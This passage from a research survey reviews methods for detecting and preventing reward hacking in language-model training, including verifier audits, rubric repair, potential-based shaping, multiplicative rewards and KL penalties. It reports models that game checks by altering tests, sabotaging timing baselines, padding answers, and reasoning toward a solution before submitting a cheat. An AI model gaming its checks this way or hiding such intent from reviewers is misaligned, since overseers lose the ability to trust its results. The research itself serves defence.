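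The hacker can read the verifier's code, an advantage the agent in training would not have. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the loop reduced a stronger model's success rate at exploiting the verifier from 76% to 0%. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, that rate fell from 39% to 17%. However, the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

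The KernelBench figure also needs a qualification. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution that did not submit its program in the standard way. The final verifier then rejected every honest attempt by the stronger models, until the researchers had the fixer relax two of the verifier's defences. After that, 98% of one model's honest attempts passed, and the attack rate stayed at 0%.

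Zeng and colleagues tested whether the search is worth repeating. They used a weaker model to repair verifiers for 102 tasks, then attacked them with Claude Opus 5, which had succeeded in 69.9% of attempts before the repairs. A single repair based on up to 15 attacks reduced this rate to 24.5%. Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair reduced it to 12.1%, and honest solutions passed only slightly less often than before.

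### Confirming exploits by running them

An attacker told to cheat sometimes solves the task by accident. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much this can distort the results. Rajan asked language models for patches that would pass a software project's tests without fixing the reported bug. Rajan counted a patch as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the project's own fix when both ran on the same inputs.

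The first version of the paper reported that 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. The comparison reduced this to 11 (22.4%), because three of the tasks accepted only the correct fix. When the attacker did not see the correct fix in advance, 31% of its supposed exploits matched it, because the shortest way to pass the tests was often to repair the bug.

A patch that behaves differently from the project's fix may still be correct. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% of tasks accepted a patch that differed from the fix on some input, but only 21.8% accepted one that differed on an input described in the bug report. The second figure is better evidence that patches fail to meet the report's requirements.

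Repairs need the same kind of check. Language models wrote new tests to block exploits, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Training on those faulty tests would have punished the right behaviour.

### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies attack and repair to rubrics. The system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real. A repair agent then rewrites the rubric. The system keeps the new version only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer approves the changes. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

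The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Rubrics written in one step scored the better answer higher 70.11% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 77.09% for RubricArmor. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer that contained them, accuracy was only 71.69%. This supports searching for exploits rather than just asking a model to criticise its own rubric.

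Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on the rubrics, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. These comparisons show that the trained models gave better answers by the judge's standards, but they do not directly measure how much reward hacking remained.

### Which methods record combinations

Restricted play and quality-diversity search can identify combinations directly if the tester has listed the behaviours to forbid or measure. With curiosity-driven agents, a tester can look for combinations in the record of the agents' actions. The language-model methods were built to find flaws of any kind, and none shows how many behaviours an exploit needs.

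| Method | What it records |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Separate rates for three known flaws |
| Hacker-fixer loops | Whole attempts that passed the verifier |
| Rajan's audit | Patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix |
| RubricArmor | One defect for each successful attack |

A combination exploit needs all of its ingredients, so a list of several exploits for one task does not show a combination. Zhong and colleagues describe a task with three exploits. Any one of them is enough to pass, so the task stays hackable until someone blocks all three.

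Some recorded exploits are probably combinations that nobody has labelled as such. On KernelBench, one hacker got a reported speedup of 93,862 times by slowing down the reference program that its own program was timed against. This required both a score based on the ratio of the two times and an environment that let the agent's code interfere with the reference, so the exploit has an order of at least two by this report's definition. The hacker-fixer method saves whole attempts, so testers could find the order of each exploit by removing one step at a time and rerunning the attempt.

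RubricArmor is likely to miss compensation because it counts an attack as successful only if the answer receives full marks. With five equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails only the most important one scores 80%. That may be more than an honest attempt would earn, but RubricArmor would not count it as an exploit.

The Auditor has a different weakness. If an answer does harm by combining several qualities that people generally like, C may be close to 1. S is then close to 0, so the answer is unlikely to become a training example. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures aligned with the direction of human preference may need other methods.

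### What a failed search shows

A search can miss exploits if the searcher lacks skill, which is why the unskilled Motif agent never exposed the flawed oracle check. In Rajan's results, the same tests looked hackable on 22.4% of tasks with one attacker and 57.8% with another. Rajan concludes that the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

A short search can easily miss an exploit, as happened with the slowed reference program. No attacker found it in 49 attempts without access to the verifier's code, although hackers that could read the code used it twice. Those 49 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 6% per attempt. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 attempts, a search of 49 would miss it about 95% of the time, but it would appear about ten times in 10,000 training attempts. Each appearance would earn a high reward, making the next more likely.

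Rajan also used a simple test to find flaws that an attacking agent had missed. The agent had up to an hour on each of 61 scientific tasks and passed none of them. Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 tasks and corrupted them in simple ways, such as rescaling numbers or replacing them with invalid values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. The agent had finished four of those five tasks without passing. The corruption test needed no optimiser and is closer to the systematic testing that the first group recommends.

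Even when the search finds an exploit, someone has to recognise it. The optimiser returns a policy with a high score, and people or a trusted judge must decide whether the policy does what the designers want. If they overlook the same flaws that the reward fails to penalise, they will mistake the exploit for good work.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of searching answer that the searcher only has to find the exploits that the trained agent would find. Zhong and colleagues argue that two models of the same generation, trained on similar data, are likely to find similar attacks. Developers can also give the searcher advantages that the trained agent will lack, such as access to the verifier's code.

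The evidence suggests that these advantages help. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a weaker hacker that could read the code helped reduce Claude Opus 5's success rate to 12.1%. When the weaker hacker couldn't read the code, the rate fell only to 25.8%. But when Opus 5 could read the code as well, it still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts against the repaired verifiers, down from 99.3%. Many flaws therefore remained, and the protection depended partly on Opus 5 not having access to the code.

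Defenders can also point out that a confirmed exploit is conclusive, even though no method can rule out exploits with certainty. If the search finds an exploit before an agent learns it, developers can try to repair it, although a later section shows that some repairs do not last. Developers can also audit rollouts during training for exploits that the search missed.

Developers can measure how much a search should reassure them when it finds no exploit. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a reward contains a serious exploit. If their search would find such an exploit 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces that chance to about 2%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 15%. Developers could estimate the search's success rate by planting known exploits and counting how many it finds.

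*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants exploits in 89 tasks to measure how often agents use them. The exploits are either hidden solutions or readable tests, and each is a single flaw. Planting pairs of flaws that yield reward only when used together would directly test whether an optimiser can find combination exploits.

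## The case for changing how rewards combine

Systematic testing and searching can find harmful combinations, but neither can rule out the ones it did not reach. Supporters of another approach would change the reward so that whole families of combinations, even ones nobody has listed, no longer bring a higher reward. In Cameron and Velthuijsen's terms for telephone features, this approach is avoidance, while testing and searching are detection.

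A 1999 theorem supports the approach for loops. The evidence for compensation, where easy points make up for a missed important one, comes from recent experiments with language models, and the results are more mixed.

### The bicycle and the football

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a distant goal. They rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, gaining reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and losing none on the half that took it back.

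David Andre and Astro Teller had a similar problem with a football-playing robot. Possession matters in football, so they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Moving towards a goal and touching a ball are both sensible things to reward. They become exploitable when the agent can also return to its starting position without penalty, because it can then earn the same reward again.

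### Shaping that cannot pay for a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards designers can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer uses a potential, written Φ(s), which is a number assigned to every situation s. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

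Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full, and the potential works like height on a hill. Climbing 10 metres earns 10 points and descending 10 metres loses 10, so any walk that ends where it began earns nothing overall.

Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding from 100 to 90 metres away then earns 10 points, and riding back loses them. For the football robot, Φ could be 1 while it has the ball and 0 otherwise. Winning the ball then earns 1 point, losing it deducts 1, and touching it again earns nothing.

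The proof adds up the extra rewards along the agent's path. If the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every later term except the last. After T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is less than 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0 as the agent continues, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting situation, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

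The result also covers combinations of bonuses. If designers add one bonus based on Φ₁ and another based on Φ₂, their sum is a bonus based on Φ₁ + Φ₂. The two bonuses therefore cannot form a profitable loop together, and designers do not have to test the pair.

#### The conditions

The potential can depend only on the current situation, not on how the agent got there or how often it has been there. The description of the situation must therefore include everything that affects the potential.

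The discount factor in the formula must also match the one used in training. Suppose training uses γ = 0.9, the agent moves back and forth between situations with potentials of 0 and 10, and the designers leave out γ and set the reward to Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent gains 10 on the way up and loses 10 on the way down, but the loss comes one step later and counts as only 9, so the round trip gives a net gain of 1. With the correct formula, the agent gains 9 on the way up, and the loss of 10 still counts as 9, so the round trip gains nothing.

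If γ = 1 and attempts end, the potential Φ must have the same value in every final state, usually 0. Otherwise Φ(s_T) stays in the total reward and acts as a bonus for ending in a state with high potential.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any extra reward without this form may make a worse policy the best one unless the designers know more about the environment. For example, suppose γ = 1 and a bonus gives the agent a net gain each time it completes some cycle. If the environment lets the agent repeat that cycle indefinitely, the total gain eventually exceeds the reward for the task itself.

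Many agents learn by keeping Q-values, which are running estimates of how much reward will follow each action. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one given none that starts with Q-values based on the potential. The shaping is therefore only a hint about where to look, and its influence on the final policy disappears if the agent learns fully.

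#### The support desk with a potential

The designers of the support desk could use this result. They keep the 2 points for closing a genuine ticket, drop the point for opening a follow-up, and choose the potential

Φ = −2 × (number of open follow-ups), with γ = 1.

The agent now loses 2 points when it opens a follow-up and gains 2 when it closes one. When the session ends, the potential returns to 0, so the agent gets back 2 points for each follow-up still open.

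| Policy | Original total | Genuine tickets | Opening and closing follow-ups | Session end | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open follow-ups only | 3 | 0 | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Close genuine tickets only | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Intended mix | 9 | 6 | −6 | +6 | 6 |
| Open-and-close loop | 30 | 0 | −20 + 20 | 0 | 0 |

The loop's reward falls from 30 points to 0 without the designers needing to know the loop existed. The same is true of any longer or stranger sequence of openings and closings that returns the desk to an earlier state.

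But the intended mix now earns less than handling genuine tickets alone. A potential cannot make follow-ups worth opening, because it doesn't change how the main reward ranks policies, and the main reward no longer includes follow-ups. If the designers want follow-ups, they have to add them back to the main reward. They could award 1 point for each follow-up still open when the session ends, up to the cap of 3. The mix then earns 9 points, genuine tickets alone earn 8, and a loop can collect at most 3 however long it runs.

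The theorem does not cover that extra reward, so an agent could still earn the 3 points with follow-ups that no customer needs. More generally, if an exploit is already the best policy under the main reward, it remains the best after potential-based shaping. The hallucination trick in Motif relied on a flaw in the task reward, so no potential function would have removed it. In CoastRunners, the main reward was the game's own score, so the researchers would have had to replace that score instead of adding to it.

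### Why a weighted sum favours the cheapest criteria

Compensation needs a different remedy, because a policy can neglect the most important item on a rubric without repeating itself. A weighted sum rewards each criterion at a fixed rate, however hard it is to meet. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, and wᵢ the weight of that criterion. If all the weights are positive and training raises pᵢ by 0.1, the expected reward rises by 0.1 × wᵢ / (sum of the weights), regardless of the rest of the answer. Among criteria of equal weight, the best target for training is therefore the one the model can improve most easily.

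*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an experiment in which researchers trained small language models on medical questions with such a reward. They gave the models two scores out of 100, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well answers meet the detailed rubric for each question in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and it resembles the score that training optimises. Appropriateness measures how well answers meet criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that the researchers kept out of training. One criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

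Training the 4-billion-parameter model raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that training had worked. The answers also became about four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case, one of which is that the emergency referral should not be too wordy or indirect.

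#### Editing answers before training

The researchers also showed that developers could have seen the incentive in advance. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained models do, and recorded how the reward changed. The table gives the average change, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in all-must-hold groups | ProRubric |
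|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item adds 7.3 points and deleting the key advice subtracts 0.9, so an answer that does both gains about 6 points. Rewording alone changes the reward by about 1 point, so the 0.9-point penalty is too small to distinguish from noise.

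This is close to what supporters of systematic testing recommend, since the researchers made each change themselves and checked how it affected the reward, which needs no training run. But they had to think of the edits first, and they chose them to match behaviour they had seen in trained models.

### Grouping criteria so that they must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups. A language model does this once for each question before training. For medical questions, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next.

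For each criterion, let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it does not. For a criterion that describes something to avoid, complying means not doing it. Group k passes only if every criterion in it passes:

Sₖ = product of qᵢ for all criteria i in group k.

The group's weight Wₖ is the sum of the sizes of its criteria's weights, and the reward is

R = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K).

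This changes how much the model gains from improving one criterion. If the criteria pass or fail independently, each unit of increase in pᵢ raises the expected reward by

(Wₖ / sum of all group weights) × (product of pⱼ for the other criteria j in the group).

In an invented example, a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and three of them form a group. The model has a 0.2 probability of correctly stating how urgent the case is, a 0.9 probability of reminding the patient to drink water, and a 0.8 probability of giving the right dose. The table shows how much the expected reward rises if training increases one of these probabilities by 0.1.

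| Improvement | Weighted sum | All three must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency, 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0216 |
| Water, 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0048 |

Under the weighted sum, the model gains equally from either improvement. In the group, it gains 4.5 times as much from improving the decision about urgency, because that decision is usually what stops the group from passing.

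Grouping affects only what the criteria mention. If no criterion forbids a needless test or a buried referral, the product does not penalise them. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole group however good the rest of it is.

One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric had 32 criteria whose weights sum to 233. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). The first group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, and the second fails if the answer offers only harmless explanations.

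In training, the judge reads the description of each group and returns a single verdict. The formula is idealised, because the judge does not score the criteria one by one and multiply the results.

### Whether the aggregation was the cause

The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model with many variants of the reward. The scores for trained models are averages over three runs, and the last column gives the mean answer length in characters.

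| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, important criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong pull towards the untrained model | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria in all-must-hold groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
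| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about 1 of the 28 points of lost appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight of duplicates and formatting did not help either. A strong penalty for moving away from the model as it was before training restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

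Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points. ProRubric recovered 10.8 and achieved higher coverage than the weighted sum. With the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 29.5 under the weighted sum and 45.8 under ProRubric. These comparisons are good evidence that the aggregation method caused much of the damage in medicine.

These results are weaker evidence for the all-must-hold rule itself. Partial credit for each group did about as well, and so did asking the judge for one overall score from 1 to 10, so the paper does not claim that the strict rule is better. None of the successful variants has the judge score each criterion separately and add up the results.

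The wording of the criteria also mattered. On science questions, where appropriateness means a different set of general criteria, regrouping the original text or scoring it as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In dialogue, changing only how the scores were combined was nearly enough. On writing tasks, training with a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, so adding up criteria is not always harmful.

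ProRubric's medical model still scored 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, and the judges disagree about which model gives better answers overall. The language model that measured appropriateness had also written ProRubric's groups, which could have favoured ProRubric. When the researchers had a different model write the groups, the score in one run changed by less than 2 points.

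Another result in the paper complicates the case for any new way of combining rewards. Instead of maximising a reward, the researchers trained a model to imitate answers that were each the best of six according to a rubric. This model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. The result supports the diagnosis, because similar rubrics did no damage when they only selected examples. It also suggests that a developer interested only in medical answers might do better by not optimising a rubric directly. However, imitation led to worse performance elsewhere, including a drop of 12 points on a set of difficult science questions at the larger model size.

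### Bonuses that depend on a correct answer

When a task has an answer that a program can check, designers can make every other part of the reward depend on it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent with 4 billion parameters and a reward of five parts:

- F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the words of the answer overlap with the correct answer.
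- A bonus for grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supports the answer.
- A penalty for the number of searches.
- A penalty for repeating similar searches.
- A penalty for malformed commands.

The original reward was a weighted sum, so the agent received the bonus and avoided the penalties whether or not its answer was right. By step 1,000 of training, the grounding measure had reached about 88% and the agent was making about one search per question. Its average accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Accuracy was therefore already falling before step 1,302, which is roughly where Verma places the turning point. At step 1,302 the answers became so long that the length limit cut them off, and the run collapsed. Doubling the limit only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

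Verma replaced the sum with a correctness gate. If B is the weighted total of the grounding bonus and the three penalties, the new reward is

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × B,

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The factor in front of B is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A wrong answer with perfect grounding therefore earns nothing. The factor rises smoothly, so the agent still gets some guidance when its answer is partly right.

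Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking, but the evidence comes from one person's small training runs, and the gate had a smaller effect in a later comparison. When Verma removed it from the improved system, training got worse but did not collapse, so other changes must have contributed to the system's stability. An agent trained on F1 alone did collapse, after making more and more pointless searches, so the extra terms were useful even though adding them up was risky.

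#### Multiplying instead of adding

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compared a product with a sum directly. Their method, VARL, trains a language model together with a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the first model's solutions from a set of example solutions. The reward is

R = C × D,

where C is 1 if the solution passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the solution is one of the examples. The alternative was C + D.

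One of their tasks was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model submits its solution along with the test that will check it. The model is supposed to return the test unchanged, but it can pass by altering the test. Models trained on C alone learned to do this, and their cheating rate stayed above 96% even when the researchers penalised them for moving away from their starting point. With VARL the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

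A hypothetical example shows why the product helps. Suppose an honest attempt gets D = 0.5, a tampered test gets D = 0.05, and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time at the start of training.

| Strategy | Average C | D | Average C + D | Average C × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to solve the puzzle | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Alter the test | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Cheating earns more than honest work on average when the rewards are added, but less when they are multiplied. If the model could already solve 60% of the puzzles, honest attempts would average 1.1 under the sum and earn more than cheating there too. But a model that learns to cheat early may never make enough honest attempts to reach that level.

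Damani and colleagues found that the product did substantially better on this puzzle, but the choice made little difference on a bug-fixing task. In that task, the discriminator gave higher scores to small edits because people usually fix bugs that way, and small edits did not conflict with passing the tests. A product therefore seems to matter most when the agent can score highly on one part by giving up the other.

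The result also depends on the discriminator, which kept learning during training. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, and Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had by then learned to detect it. About 10% of their example solutions contained the same cheat. They do not claim that the method would always prevent reward hacking.

### Strict conditions give the agent less to learn from

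An answer earns a reward less often when it has to meet more conditions at once. ProRubric used a training method in which the model generates eight answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a model meets each criterion with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and all the criteria have to hold.

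| Criteria that must all hold | Chance that one answer passes | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 99% |

The experiments show a milder version of this problem. When the researchers merged all of ProRubric's groups into one, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets. Coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5, but appropriateness did not decline.

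Verma gives a similar warning about the correctness gate. If the agent almost never gets a partly correct answer, the gate is nearly always shut and the other reward terms cannot guide the agent. Verma suggests giving the agent examples to imitate first, or starting it on easier questions. Designers often add small rewards because the main one is hard to reach, as with the oracle in NetHack, and a strict condition can bring that difficulty back. Potential-based shaping avoids this conflict because it can guide an agent at every step without rewarding it for repeating a loop.

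### Compensation between groups

ProRubric still adds the groups together, so a good result in one can make up for failure in another. In the car-accident example, an answer that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%. This is an improvement on the original rubric, where an answer that missed one criterion of weight 10 would lose only about 4%.

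The trained model still exploited the reward by adding relevant material that nobody had asked for, which could complete another group. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. In a repeat of the experiment, grouping slowed and reduced the decline in appropriateness but did not stop it. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 training steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3.

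Using a single group would remove compensation between groups, but it would also reduce coverage, as described above. Designers therefore have to choose how much compensation to accept to get a reward the model can learn from.

Adding a missing criterion to the rubric can also help. The researchers added to every rubric a criterion for whether the answer addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. Appropriateness under the weighted sum then rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria achieved. With the same addition, ProRubric's score rose to 43.1. The test is generous because the new criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria. Even so, the result suggests that a missing criterion can matter as much as how the others are combined.

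### Products have holes of their own

Multiplying scores blocks some combinations and makes others profitable. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, report an example from an audit of the tasks they used to train teams of language-model agents. One task asked for a program that distinguishes valid from invalid cryptographic test cases. For each group of cases, the reward multiplied two pass rates:

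(share of valid cases judged correctly) × (share of invalid cases judged correctly).

A program that accepts everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that rejects everything scores 0 × 1 = 0, so the designers had evidently guarded against constant answers. But a program that tosses a coin for each case gets about half of each kind right, and scores about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on every group without doing any cryptography.

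Zarov and colleagues simulated such a guesser, and it scored about 12,200 points. A partial but honest reference program scored 1,500. They did not see an agent use the trick in training, but it fits the pattern of a combination exploit because always accepting and always rejecting each earn nothing, while a mixture of the two earns a quarter of the available reward.

Their remedy for this kind of flaw is to correct the score for chance, for example with a measure called Youden's J:

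J = (share of valid cases judged correctly) + (share of invalid cases judged correctly) − 1.

Accepting everything, rejecting everything and tossing a coin all score 0, and a perfect program scores 1. Here a sum is safer than a product, so neither rule is safe in general. Zarov and colleagues also recommend running trivial programs, such as ones that output nothing or always give the same answer, through every reward to confirm that they score about zero. Those checks alone would have missed the coin toss, because the original product already gave constant answers a score of zero.

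Another problem, which Damani and colleagues point out, is that the agent may lose reward by being correct if the second factor in a product can be negative. The correctness gate has this weakness if its penalties are large. For example, if an agent's penalties bring B to −2, a perfect answer earns 1 − 0.73 × 2 = −0.46, while a completely wrong answer earns 0 because the gate removes the penalties along with the bonus. Designers can prevent this by limiting the total penalty, or by using a second factor that is never negative, as VARL does.

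Multiplying rewards also does not prevent loops. In the earlier support-desk calculation, multiplying the points for opening and closing gave the loop an even larger lead. Potential-based shaping does not address compensation, because it leaves the ranking of complete policies unchanged. A designer therefore needs two separate changes to guard against both loops and compensation.

The hardest case for this approach is two behaviours that are useful separately but harmful together, such as the earlier email change and password reset. An all-must-hold group would make this worse, because the agent would earn nothing for either behaviour alone and the full 5 points for both. A failure clause could help by voiding the reward whenever a stranger gains access to an account. The designers would have to name that outcome, but not every combination of actions that leads to it. The clause would protect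 customers only if the judge could tell from the transcript that the person asking was a stranger.

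## The case for expecting gaps and auditing during training

Advance tests, searches and redesigned rewards all leave some combinations unchecked. Supporters of a fourth approach therefore plan for exploits that nobody has found. They would limit how far training optimizes any fixed reward, so that an undetected exploit does less damage. They would also examine rollouts throughout training, so that developers can repair the reward soon after an agent begins to exploit it.

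In an audit, the agent being trained searches for flaws. Zarov and colleagues, who audited the tasks used to train Avalon-M1, call the agent "the most thorough auditor" because many of the flaws they fixed were first discovered in rollouts rather than by people reading the code.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

One common limit is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Write π₀ for the policy before training, π for the current policy and y for a possible session or answer. The divergence is

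KL(π, π₀) = sum over all y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

which is 0 when the two policies are identical. Training then maximises

(average reward) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting point. The policy that maximises this gives each y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β).

A high reward R(y) multiplies the original probability, so behaviour that was very rare before training needs a far higher reward than other behaviour to become common.

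Suppose that before training, the support-desk agent runs the 30-point loop once for every million sessions of the intended mix of work, which earns 9 points. The table shows the result of training to the optimum. Its last column shows how much training favours the intended mix over handling only genuine tickets, which earns 8 points.

| β | Loop sessions per session of the intended mix | Rise in the odds of the intended mix over genuine tickets alone |
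|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00007 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 1,300 | 2.7 times |

The loop stays uncommon at β = 2 but takes over almost completely at β = 1. A designer who doesn't know the loop exists cannot tell which side of the threshold a given β is on. Raising β for safety also weakens the useful lesson, as the last column shows.

The penalty does help the designers when an exploit needs several unusual ingredients. Making a behaviour universal incurs a penalty of about β × log(1/p), where p is the behaviour's original probability. If two independent ingredients each appear in one session in 1,000, each adds 6.9β, so the penalty for the combination is 13.8β. But a useful new skill may be just as rare at first, and it would then incur the same penalty.

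The experimental evidence for the penalty is mixed. In the medical experiments with ProRubric, a strong penalty protected the answers mainly by preventing the model from learning much. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming tasks with flawed tests, setting the penalty's strength, β, to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to cheat under most of these settings. A wider comparison on one model, with β up to 0.1, suggested that it learned to cheat faster when the penalty was lower.

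Golechha and colleagues also noticed that, with the higher penalty, a model more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem and then submitted a cheat anyway. This possible side effect would hinder an auditor who relies on the reasoning, but it comes from only a few runs, and the researchers don't claim to have established the cause.

### Stopping before quality falls

Developers can also end training early. The case for this goes back to *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied learned reward models. They found that the gold reward, a more trusted measure of quality than the score being optimised, rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

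Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained language models on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to use on every training answer.

In the medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

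The size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence, because one judge may give higher scores in general. One score falling while the other rises is better evidence, because a constant difference between the judges cannot cause that. It could still mislead if the stronger judge's errors changed as the answers changed.

A developer who saw these curves could have kept the medical model from step 240. But early stopping requires a trusted measure throughout training that includes the harm the exploit does. Training on many tasks at once may also leave no good place to stop, because an agent can begin to exploit one task while still improving at others.

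### Using several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Developers can average the scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest. Suppose three models score the earlier combination of an email change and a password reset at 5, 5 and −12. Using the lowest score discourages the agent from this dangerous combination, even though two of the models scored it positively.

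An ensemble works only if its models make different mistakes. If all three add up the values of the separate behaviours, they will all give the pair 5 points. A 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also cost more, because developers have to train and run the extra models.

### Rubric Dropout

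Yang and colleagues wanted some of the benefit of an ensemble without the cost. At each training step, their method ignores a random share f of the criteria in a rubric, always keeping at least three. If mᵢ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

R = (sum of mᵢwᵢsᵢ) / (sum of mᵢwᵢ),

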